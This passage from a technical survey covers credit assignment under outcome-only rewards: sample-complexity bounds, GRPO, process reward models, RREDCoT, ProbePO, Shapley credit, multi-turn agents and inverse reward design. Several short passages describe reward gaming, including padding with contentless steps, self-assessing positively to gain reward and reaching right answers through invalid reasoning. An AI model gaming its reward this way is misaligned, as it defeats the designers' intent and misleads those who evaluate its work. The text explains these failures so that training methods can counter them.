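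So every route to $s$ has accumulated nearly the same error $\Phi(s)$. As with exact totals, what remains is potential shaping, though here only approximately:

$$f(s,a) \approx \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The errors therefore nearly cancel along any path made of such steps, even if the data never contained that path. States where the argument fails are rare in the data, and a new policy can visit them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often. The result is

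$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(\tau)^2] \le c\, H^3\, C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(\tau)^2],$$

where $f(\tau)$ is the error on a whole trajectory and $c$ is a constant, 7,425 in the proof. One factor of $H$ appears because any of the $H$ steps may be a bad one. The other two appear because small errors at $H$ steps can add up before we square them.

The theorem therefore promises step rewards that are accurate only up to approximate shaping.

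The argument also depends on different trajectories passing through the same states. If the corridor agent's state listed every lane it had chosen so far, no two routes would merge, and $C$ would rise from 2 to $2^{100}$. Jia and colleagues point out that the same is true of language models when each token counts as an action, since the state is then the entire text so far. Their theorem still holds in that case, but its guarantee is useful only if the data already contain most of the texts that a better policy would write.

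Jia and colleagues extend the result to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. This multiplies the error bound by $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total. For $V = 5$, that factor is about 110,000.

### Advantages as step rewards

A learner that can restart an episode from the middle has another way to turn outcomes into step rewards. It takes an action in some state, follows a fixed policy $\mu$ to the end, and repeats this to estimate the action's average outcome. It must then choose which function of these averages to use as the reward.

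Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage $A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s)$ works for any $\mu$, even a bad one. On average, the advantage of a step is its reward plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. This is potential shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, so the best policies stay the same and

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu),$$

where $J_{A^\mu}$ is the expected sum of advantages.

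Using $Q^\mu$ itself as the reward can fail. In one counterexample, the agent first chooses between rooms B and C, which earns no reward. In room B, a good action earns 1 and a bad one 0, while in room C they earn 0.67 and 0.5. The policy $\mu$ goes to B and takes the bad action in either room.

| Plan | True total | Sum of $Q^\mu$ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room B, good action | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
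| Room C, good action | 0 + 0.67 = 0.67 | 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17 | 0.5 + 0.17 = 0.67 |

With $Q^\mu$ as the reward, the agent goes to room C and loses a third of the best possible total. This reward includes the 0.5 that $\mu$ would earn in room C both when the agent enters the room and when it acts there, whereas the advantage subtracts it the second time.

A valid reward may not help the learner. If $\mu$ never opens the door in the key-to-door task, the advantages put all the reward on opening the door, which is the same as the original late reward. Estimation errors also add up over a long episode. If the estimated advantages have a root-mean-square error of $e$ and the learner optimizes them perfectly, the policy's loss is at most $2H\sqrt{C}\,e$. For 100 steps and $C = 2$, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 with this bound requires an $e$ of about 0.00035. If outcomes are yes/no and each state-action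 pair needs its own estimate, that could take two million restarts per pair. A network shares information between similar pairs, so this worst case is probably far too pessimistic in practice.

### Exploring with totals only

A learner that collects its own data can't take good coverage for granted. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that fitting the rewards first and then exploring can go wrong permanently. In their example, every episode has two steps, only the second action matters, and two reward functions are possible:

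| Candidate | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Under both candidates, an episode with action 2 has a total of 0.39. A learner that has seen only such episodes may settle on the rival, under which action 2 is best. It then keeps choosing action 2 and never sees the total for the other action, which would correct it. It loses only 0.01 per episode, but the loss continues indefinitely. The method for fixed datasets also fits the rewards first, but it avoids this problem because good coverage means that the data already include both actions.

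Chen and colleagues solve the problem by choosing the reward function and the value function together. Before each round, their algorithm picks the pair $(f, R)$ that maximizes

$$\lambda f(s_0) - L_{\text{Bellman}}(f, R) - L_{\text{total}}(R).$$

The first term favours pairs that assign a high value to the starting state. $L_{\text{total}}$ is the squared error on the observed totals. $L_{\text{Bellman}}$ measures how far $f$ is from satisfying the rule that an action's value equals its reward under $R$ plus the best value available in the next state. In the example, the true reward fits the data as well as the rival does and gives a starting value of 0.40 instead of 0.39, so the learner tries action 1.

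The algorithm then runs $H$ episodes. In the first, it follows the new policy for one step and a fixed reference policy for the rest. In the second, it follows the new policy for two steps, and so on. The totals show how the outcome changes as the algorithm follows the new policy for more steps.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

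up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ measures the size of the function classes, and $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability, is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. In the corridor it is 2. This is only about $H$ times the bound for a comparable algorithm with step feedback.

The guarantee also requires the candidates to include good approximations to the true reward and the optimal values. It further requires Bellman completeness, which means that there is a class of functions that can represent the result of looking one step ahead from any candidate value function under any candidate reward. This condition is demanding because adding candidates can break it. The optimization is also hard to carry out.

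Both problems are milder if nothing in the environment is random. An episode's total reward then equals the sum of $Q^*(s_h,a_h) - V^*(s_{h+1})$ over its steps, so the learner can fit value functions directly to the totals, without a separate reward model or the completeness condition. The bound for this simpler algorithm grows with $H^4$ instead of $H^3$.

### When totals cancel the useful hints

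Chen and colleagues also construct tasks in which outcome feedback is exponentially worse, although episodes have only two steps and the learner knows all the transitions. The first action picks a direction $a$ from a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space. One of them, $v$, is the target. Let $x$ be the inner product of $a$ and $v$, which is 1 if the agent has picked the target and at most 2/3 otherwise. The expected rewards for the two steps are

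$$r_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 + x + \max(0,\, x - \tfrac{2}{3})\right], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[1 - x\right].$$

With step feedback, every guess helps locate the target, because the second reward falls as the agent's direction gets closer to it. The learner needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

In the total, $x$ cancels:

$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\max(0,\, x - \tfrac{2}{3}).$$

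The expected total is 0.78 for the target direction and 0.67 for every other direction, however close it is to the target. The learner can only try directions one by one, and the number of directions grows exponentially with $d$. In 200 dimensions, the set can contain about $4 \times 10^{17}$ directions, while $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 4 million for $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The hint that disappears from the totals is a shaping term, which guides the search without changing which policy is best. Step feedback can therefore be valuable because it includes this term, which totals can't reveal. This seems relevant to human evaluators, who may well score a step by whether it brings the agent closer to success.

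The construction is consistent with the upper bounds. Each direction leads to its own state, so no dataset can cover all of them well, and $C_{\text{cov}}$ equals the number of directions. The upper bound for outcome feedback is therefore exponentially large too. A learner with step feedback avoids this exponential dependence because the second reward is linear in $d$ unknown numbers, whereas the total is flat almost everywhere. If all step rewards were linear in known features, the total would be too, which is why the earlier regret bounds for linear rewards avoid an exponential gap.

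### Signals that fade over a long chain

The amount of data needed can also grow exponentially when later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) considers processes such as production lines and chains of reasoning, where an inspector checks only the final result, and studies how many results it takes to tell whether step $t$ was sound or faulty.

Suppose an item is in either a good or a bad condition, and each later step switches its condition with probability $p$. A fault early on then says less and less about the final condition. Emadi measures the difference between the two cases by the chi-squared divergence, $\Delta^2$ right after step $t$. Each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of it, where $\eta = (1-2p)^2$ in this example. To keep the two error probabilities (a false alarm and a missed fault) to a sum of at most $\epsilon$, the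 number of outcomes must be at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}.$$

For a fixed $n$, the critical horizon is the distance $H - t$ at which a test stops being reliable. With $\eta = 0.9$, doubling the number of outcomes extends this horizon by fewer than seven steps.

The table shows the bound for a step 100 steps before the outcome, with $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The last column follows from the same divergence.

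| $\eta$ | Outcomes needed, at least | Largest effect of the step on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 305,000 | 0.0008 |
| 0.7 | $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.000000003 |

Steps that are impossible to evaluate from outcome feedback hardly affect the result, so an agent that only needs to succeed loses almost nothing by ignoring them. But being unable to evaluate them is a real problem for a manager who wants to find a faulty machine.

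That can change as the agent improves. If a proof is valid only when all its steps are, and the agent gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, a correct first step is followed by 100 more correct ones in only 0.003 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent accuracy, the figure is 37 per cent. An early mistake that barely affected the success rate before now lowers it substantially, which makes the mistake much easier to detect from outcomes. A learner may therefore be able to improve the late steps first, then the earlier ones.

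Emadi attributes the conflict with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which worsens exponentially with length in this setting. This explanation works well if the state is the full text of an argument, but it doesn't fit the good-or-bad example, where each condition occurs about half the time and no policy could visit one more than twice as often. The two theorems are compatible even there, because Jia and colleagues guarantee a policy's total to within some error, and an effect of 0.000000003 is far smaller than any error a learner would care about.

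Emadi's lower bound also covers only tests that use outcomes alone. A learner that can see the item's condition at each step could measure how often good items stay good, find out from the outcomes which final condition succeeds, and work out which early condition is better. With $\eta = 0.7$, a good item stays good about 92 per cent of the time, which doesn't take many episodes to notice. But the learner has to recognize the condition. A language model sees the words of an argument, and recognizing that two differently worded arguments are in the same logical condition may be most of the difficulty.

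A few intermediate inspections help a lot if the outcome is the only other evidence. Emadi proves that evenly spaced inspections are best when every step blurs the signal equally. With $\eta = 0.7$ and 100 steps, three inspections reduce the longest gap to 25 steps and the lower bound from $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ to about 60,000. This is consistent with Du and colleagues' finding that extra subtotals barely reduce regret, because an inspection checks the item's condition before later steps can blur it, whereas their subtotals only divide up a sum that the learner already sees.

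### What a polynomial factor costs at 100 steps

Some proven gaps are much smaller. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) proves a gap of order $n/\log n$ for chains of thought, in which a language model writes $n$ intermediate steps before its answer. The gap depends on a condition Guo calls chain non-redundancy. With natural logarithms and no constant factor, it is a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 22 for 100. A gap of this size is well within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow.

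The next table shows how many times more data outcome feedback would need at 100 steps according to each result.

| Result | Factor | At 100 steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, chains of thought | $n/\log n$ | 22 | Proven separation |
| Chen and colleagues, online with good coverage | $H$ | 100 | Two upper bounds |
| Lancewicki and Mansour, adversarial losses | $H^2$ | 10,000 | Lower bound for totals, upper bound for steps |
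| Emadi, first step, $\eta = 0.9$ | $(1/\eta)^H$ | 38,000 | Lower bound for tests of outcomes alone |
| Jia and colleagues, fixed dataset | $H^3$ | 1,000,000 | Two upper bounds |

Lancewicki and Mansour's factor is $H^2$ here because when regret is $H$ times as high, it takes $H^2$ times as many episodes to bring the average regret down to the same level. At this length, the polynomial $H^3$ is larger than Emadi's exponential, so a method whose data requirement is polynomial can still need an impractical amount of data.

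However, a ratio of two upper bounds doesn't show that a gap exists. Jia and colleagues suspect that their $H^3$ comes from the step in the proof that moves from the data to a new policy, and they leave open whether it can be reduced. The corridor shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose that each of its 200 rewards takes one of ten values and that we want to estimate the value of always going left to within 0.1. With the constants in the proof, the bound is about $10^{16}$ episodes. But the totals are exact, so about 101 episodes with varied lane choices give enough linear equations to determine the value of every policy. With step feedback, about 12 random episodes would probably show both lanes at every position, so the real ratio in this task is about 8.

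If scoring every step costs a hundred times as much as scoring the result, and the episodes themselves cost little, outcome feedback is cheaper whenever it needs less than a hundred times as many episodes. This is clearly the case in the corridor but not in the game of hot and cold. For tasks in between, the theorems don't determine which kind of feedback is cheaper, and a small trial with both would be more informative than any of these bounds.

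## Outcome rewards in language model training

Language models are now the largest application of outcome feedback. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and then gives an answer. A program compares the answer with the known solution and returns a reward of 1 or 0. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts typical lengths at about 500 tokens for school-level maths problems. For DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, it gives about 23,000 tokens on the AIME maths competition, so a single reward has to guide about 23,000 token choices.

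As before, each token is an action and the state is all the text so far. Let $V_t$ be the chance of a correct final answer if the current model continues from token $t$, and let $R$ be the outcome. As Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *ProbePO*, the advantage of each token is then the change in that chance:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = R - V_0.$$

Apart from the constant $V_0$, this is what RUDDER would produce with a perfect predictor. But nobody knows $V_t$, and estimating it for every token would take far too much computation.

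### The same credit for every token

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024 and now the most popular algorithm for this kind of training, avoids the difficulty by not estimating $V_t$ at all. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and every token of response $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one of four responses is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

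| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training makes the tokens of response 1 more likely and those of the other responses less likely. If response 1 contains a 500-token detour, each token in the detour gets +1.73, the same as each token in the step that later repairs it. If response 2 is sound until an arithmetic slip in the last line, the tokens in its sound steps still get −0.58 each.

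This is crude, but many of the errors average out. If the four responses are equally long, an opening they all share gets no net update, because the four advantages sum to zero. Equal length matters because the original GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens. Over many prompts, a useful step occurs more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, so it gets positive credit on average. GRPO is in effect a Monte Carlo method and has the noise typical of one. A group in which all the responses are correct or all are wrong provides no learning signal, because every advantage is zero.

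### Step labels from people, and what replaced them

An alternative is to have people judge every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their labellers marked the steps of model-written maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

They used the labels to train a process reward model, a network that predicts the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, but if one of those steps falls to 0.30, the score drops to 0.25. A single bad step can therefore sharply lower a solution's score, much as one careless intersection lowered the passenger's rating of a drive.

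An outcome reward model, trained for comparison, predicted only whether the final answer was right. Each reward model then picked the solution it scored highest from many written by a fixed model. The process reward model's picks were correct on 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. It beat both the outcome reward model and a majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process reward model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome reward model 63.8 and majority voting 61.3.

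The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical ones. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, and the smaller models differed only in the type of label. Process supervision again gave better results at every dataset size. This is strong evidence that step labels make a reward model better at evaluating finished solutions, but it doesn't show that they improve reasoning, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores. An earlier study had found the two kinds of supervision about equally good on grade-school maths, so the advantage may also depend on harder problems, a stronger base model or more labels.

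Human labels are expensive, and later work largely replaced them with automatic ones. Zhang describes how Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method, labels a step by letting a model continue from it several times. The step counts as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. OmegaPRM reduces the computation with a divide-and-conquer search. These automatic labels measure whether a step tends to lead to the right answer, whereas a person judges whether the step is valid.

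Another problem with training a model directly on predicted step rewards is that, if the rewards are summed, the model can collect more by writing safe steps that contribute nothing. PURE, a 2025 method, therefore values a partial solution by the lowest reward among its future steps instead of the sum. Ten extra steps with a predicted reward of 0.9 each would add 9 to the sum, but they can't raise the minimum.

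DeepSeek-R1 showed that GRPO with only a check of the final answer can produce long and effective chains of thought. Step-level supervision is still used, but much recent work tries to infer step-level credit from the outcome instead of collecting separate labels. Zhang's survey, which first appeared in April 2026 and now covers papers up to the end of July, includes 56 methods for assigning credit in language model training. It sorts them by the unit that gets credit (a token, a segment, a turn or a whole agent) and by how they compute that credit.

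A method's output matters more for our purposes. A process reward model is a learned reward that can score new solutions without an answer key, but a model trained on it can exploit its mistakes. A value estimate predicts the current model's chance of success from a given point, so it goes out of date as the model improves. A redistribution only divides the credit for one response among its parts, and the learner discards it after the update.

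### RREDCoT: weights from a reference solution

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to chains of thought. Sepp Hochreiter is an author of both papers. RUDDER needed a separate network to predict the total, but RREDCoT uses the language model itself. This assumes that the training data include a correct answer and a worked solution.

The method first splits the response at simple markers such as line breaks. It then repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair of segments with the lowest combined entropy until the desired number of segments remains. Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next-token prediction was, so the method mostly merges stretches where the next token was predictable. Ielanskyi and colleagues use markers as well as entropy because entropy can be high when the only uncertainty is between synonyms.

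After each segment $t$, the method computes two probabilities. $\hat R_t$ is the probability that the model would assign to the reference answer if it stopped reasoning there. $\hat v_t$ is the probability that it would assign to the reference solution as a continuation. The segment's contribution is the change in both:

$$c_t = (\hat R_t - \hat R_{t-1}) + (\hat v_t - \hat v_{t-1}).$$

The model only has to process the reference text, which is much faster than generating new text. Ielanskyi and colleagues needed 100 GPU-hours to estimate the same values by sampling continuations for 30 AIME questions with up to 40 segments each. Their estimates from the reference text correlated fairly well with the sampled ones, especially late in the response.

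Finally, the method turns the contributions into weights and multiplies the response's advantage by them. GRPO would instead give each token an equal share. The weights must sum to 1 to preserve the total, as RUDDER's return equivalence requires. For example, suppose we ignore $\hat v$ and the probability of the reference answer is 0.1 at the start, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 after the first, second and third segments.

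| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Change in probability | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.8 |
| Change divided by the sum | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Change divided by the sum of absolute values | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The main experiment used the normalisation in the last row (the L1 norm), which preserves the total only if no segment has a negative contribution. The theorem about unchanged best policies therefore doesn't cover the main experiment unless its weights were positive. The L1 norm can also give a segment's update the wrong sign. A wrong response has a negative advantage in GRPO, and multiplying that advantage by a negative weight would reinforce the segment that lowered the chance of the right answer. Dividing by the sum avoids this whenever the probability of the right answer fell overall.

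Relying on a single reference solution is another weakness, because the probability of that solution may fall even as the model makes good progress by a different valid route. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could be "nonsensical" when a problem has several very different solutions, but they assume this is rare, partly because maths problems have unique answers. That isn't convincing, since a problem with one answer often has several proofs.

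The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained for 500 steps, with responses of up to 25,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five maths tests.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

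RREDCoT is ahead on four of the five tests, and its lead averages about 2 points across all five. This is promising but not conclusive. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so even the largest lead amounts to fewer than two questions. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation and used reference solutions, which GRPO doesn't use. Some of the gain may come from this extra information rather than better credit assignment.

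A smaller experiment used the model's own answer in place of the reference, with positive weights that summed to 1. RREDCoT scored higher than published models trained by GRPO on three tests and lower on two.

### ProbePO: measuring success at a few points

ProbePO, Hu and colleagues' method, needs no reference solution. It estimates $V_t$ by stopping at some point in a response, having the model finish it several times and counting the correct answers. VinePPO, an earlier method, does this at every reasoning step. ProbePO has a fixed budget of continuations, which in one experiment was 40 per group, with eight at each of five points. It chooses points where the entropy is high within the next eight tokens.

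Eight continuations give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.18. ProbePO therefore pulls each estimate toward the group's mean reward. Suppose we stop halfway through the correct response in the GRPO example and only one of eight continuations succeeds. The raw estimate is 0.125. If we give the group mean of 0.25 the weight of four extra continuations, the adjusted estimate is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.125 + 4 \times 0.25}{8 + 4} = 0.167.$$

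The first half lowered the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.167, and the second half raised it to 1. ProbePO divides these changes by the group's standard deviation, which gives −0.19 and +1.92. It then subtracts their average over the tokens and adds the result to the GRPO advantage:

| | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| ProbePO | +0.67 | +2.79 | +1.73 |

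ProbePO estimates a value but uses it only to move credit within the response. The average advantage stays the same, but this alone doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same. In this example, the unhelpful first half still gets positive credit, though much less than before. A parameter controls how strongly the method adjusts GRPO's advantages, and a larger correction could make this credit negative.

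Hu and colleagues trained three models and tested them on six maths benchmarks. ProbePO beat GRPO in all 18 comparisons. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | GRPO | ProbePO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.3 | 41.1 |

ProbePO's gains are modest but more consistent than RREDCoT's, and extra computation doesn't explain them. On Qwen3-4B, ProbePO was still 1.95 points ahead after the same training time. On DeepSeekMath-7B, VinePPO used 10.7 times as many continuations per update but averaged 17.3, slightly below GRPO. More measurements don't help if each one is noisy and the learner uses it without adjustment. In a separate test, removing the pull toward the group mean lowered ProbePO's score by 1.2 points.

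Picking the positions at random instead of by entropy also lowered performance by 1.3 points. However, entropy is only a rough guide to where the model's next choice affects success, with a correlation of about 0.27. A better guide might improve the method further.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Shapley values, from game theory, divide a team's winnings according to how much each member adds to every possible subset of the team. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) treat the actions in an episode as the team. They replace a set of the actions with fresh choices from a baseline policy and simulate what would have happened, reusing the same random events wherever the simulation is in the same situation as the real episode. The set's contribution is the real return minus the simulated one. An action's credit is how much it changes this contribution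 on average, over all the sets it could join.

The credits add up to the real return minus the return of a simulation that replaces every action. Li and colleagues prove that this subtraction doesn't change the average direction of a policy gradient update or which policies are best.

We can apply the definition to the correct response above, with the model as its own baseline and the unadjusted estimate of 0.125 at the halfway point. Replacing the first half means that the model starts again, so the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.25, a contribution of 0.75. Replacing only the second half lowers it to 0.125, a contribution of 0.875. Replacing both halves is also a fresh start, so it again contributes 0.75. The credits are

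$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.875) = 0.31, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.875) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 - 0.75) = 0.44.$$

The changes in value were −0.125 and +0.875. These changes and the Shapley credits both sum to 0.75, but the Shapley method gives the first half positive credit because this response succeeded, while a fresh start would probably have failed. Unlike a change in value, which measures whether a step improved the odds at the time, a Shapley credit also reflects how the episode turned out.

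Li and colleagues tested the method only in small simulated tasks, not on language models. In one task, the agent uses the first of its 100 actions to choose between a branch where a later action determines the reward and a branch where a coin toss does. They compared the Shapley method with ten others, including RUDDER. Without added noise, several of the ten did at least as well as the Shapley method. With heavy noise at every step, the Shapley method beat all ten, because reusing random events cancels much of the noise.

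In another task, the agent must make as many as 25 correct choices in a row and resist a shortcut at every step. Every method started with one recorded success, but only the Shapley method, combined with selective replay of important episodes, still performed well when the task required more than ten steps. It needed fewer episodes than the others but not less total simulation, because it ran 16 counterfactual versions of each episode.

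Shared randomness would probably help less with text. Changing a sentence changes the context for everything after it, so the method has to sample the rest again. The number of subsets is another obstacle, since 40 segments have about a trillion. SCAR, which Zhang covers, applies Shapley values to language models by sampling some of the subsets.

### Agents that act over many turns

Credit assignment is harder when the model is an agent that uses tools. According to Zhang, an agent that repairs software may take 20 to more than 100 turns and process 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Each turn can contain a plan, a command and the resulting output. If a wrong choice of tool at the third turn ruins the episode, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible actions that follow as much as the mistake itself.

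Sampling continuations also becomes difficult with agents. To restart a chain of thought, a model needs only the text so far, but an agent may have edited files, sent messages or loaded a web page that has since changed, so a fair restart requires restoring its whole environment. Intermediate steps are harder to check too, since nobody can tell whether a search query was good until the results arrive.

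Zhang proves that the written record is sometimes not enough to determine even the sign of an action's credit. Suppose a hidden condition determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every episode succeeds. Action A might always work, while action B works only under the condition in which the agent chose it. The records would be exactly the same if B always worked and A worked only under the condition in which the agent chose it. No amount of such data can show which action is better, but an experiment that restored the same condition and tried both actions could.

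Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well PPO's critic (its value network) ranks an agent's possible actions. They sampled several actions from the same point, continued from each one several times and compared the results with the critic's ranking. Far from the end of the episode, the ranking was barely better than chance. Their method, SCALE, also trains the critic to predict the probability of eventual success, and uses changes in this prediction as additional credit. SCALE doesn't use the prediction if it is no better than the average success rate. The method improved success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points.

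SCALE estimates a value, but other methods for agents add a new reward. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the agent write a short assessment of its progress before each action, which they convert into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. Twenty positive assessments would add 2 to the reward for a task where success is worth 1, so an agent could gain more reward by assessing itself positively than by succeeding. The added reward isn't potential shaping, so it can change the best policy. Wang and colleagues therefore introduce it only after a warm-up period and phase it out before training ends.

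A 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO completed 86.7 per cent of household tasks in a text-based simulation. This rose to 91.4 per cent when the model also wrote the assessments without being rewarded for them, and to 96.9 per cent when the assessments were rewarded. In a simulated online shop, the three figures were 71.9, 77.3 and 78.1 per cent. Much of the benefit, especially in the shop, seems to come from having the model assess its progress rather than from the extra reward.

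### When flawed reasoning gives the right answer

Treating a correct answer as evidence that the steps before it were good assumes that good steps lead to right answers and bad steps usually don't. But two sign errors can cancel, and a model can guess the right answer after an argument that proves nothing. If a dubious shortcut gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and careful reasoning only 50 per cent, outcome rewards favour the shortcut.

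In their smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained one outcome reward model on labels from checking the final answer and another on the large process reward model's labels for whole solutions. The second was noticeably better at picking correct solutions. They attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the answer check marks as correct. They also warn that the maths problems they used may exaggerate the effect.

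More precise credit assignment doesn't solve this, because $V_t$ measures the chance of a right answer, not the validity of the reasoning. When two sign errors cancel, the first lowers the chance of a right answer and the second restores it, so perfect value estimates would penalise the first and reward the second. A labeller who checks each step would mark the first error and stop there. Automatic labels based on continuations have the same weakness as the value estimates. RREDCoT's reference solution offers some protection, because errors in a solution may make the valid reference less likely as a continuation, but this isn't guaranteed.

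Redistributing a reward among steps without changing its total doesn't correct any errors in that total. If the designer wants valid reasoning but writes a reward for matching answers, that reward is a proxy, and dividing it among the steps can't make it the true reward.

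## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

A written reward usually works in the cases its designer had in mind but can fail in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava. Alice never chose a value for lava, so her software returns an arbitrary one, and the robot may drive into it.

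With inverse reward design (IRD), the robot would instead treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, taking into account that she wrote it for dirt and grass.

### The reward design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the reward design problem, which Singh and colleagues formalized in 2010. It has four parts: the true reward $r^*$, a training environment $\tilde M$ without a reward, a set of proxy rewards to choose from, and a model of how the agent behaves when it optimizes a given proxy. The designer looks for a proxy $\tilde r$ that makes the agent earn a high true reward in $\tilde M$. *RDA* (2026) states a similar problem for current systems, but replaces the true reward with an instruction, such as a text or video, and a score for how well the trained policy follows it.

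Singh and colleagues studied agents with limited abilities, which may do better with a reward that differs from the true one. In IRD, the designer is the one with limited abilities. The robot knows the training environment, the set of possible proxies, the agent model and the proxy the designer chose, and has to infer $r^*$.

IRD resembles inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from demonstrations of good behaviour, but its evidence is a written reward function instead of a demonstration. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare IRD to how people interpret language. If someone says that some of the apples are red, we usually conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

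The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces earns a high true reward in the training environment. Two possible true rewards that lead to the same training behaviour therefore explain the proxy equally well, even if one looks much more like the proxy.

### The likelihood of a proxy

Rewards in IRD are linear. A trajectory $\tau$ has a list of features $\phi(\tau)$, such as the number of steps on each terrain, and its total is $w^\top \phi(\tau)$ for some weights $w$. Let $\tilde w$ be the proxy's weights and $w^*$ the true ones. The agent model makes a trajectory more likely the higher its total under the proxy, with a probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w^\top \phi(\tau))$. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average features of the trajectories that result in training. The probability that the designer chooses $\tilde w$ is then

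$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at choosing proxies. At $\beta = 0$ she picks one at random, so her choice provides no evidence. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always picks one of the best proxies for the training environment.

Bayes' rule turns this around. For each candidate $w$, the robot multiplies the probability of the designer's choice by the prior probability of $w$:

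$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{v})\, dv.$$

The integral runs over every proxy $v$ the designer could have chosen, and $\phi_v$ is the average features that $v$ would produce in training.

For example, the robot on dirt and grass might train with two routes to the target, one with six dirt steps and one with three grass steps. The designer writes −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 10 for the target, so the robot takes the dirt route. We consider four candidates for the true reward. All have −1 for dirt and 10 for the target, but they differ on grass and on lava, which the training environment doesn't contain. For simplicity, we assume that the robot always takes the better route under its proxy, that half of the possible proxies lead it to each route, and that all four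 candidates are equally likely beforehand.

| Grass | Lava | True total, dirt route | True total, grass route | Posterior, $\beta = 0.1$ | Posterior, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −20 | 4 | 1 | 29% | 48% |
| −3 | +20 | 4 | 1 | 29% | 48% |
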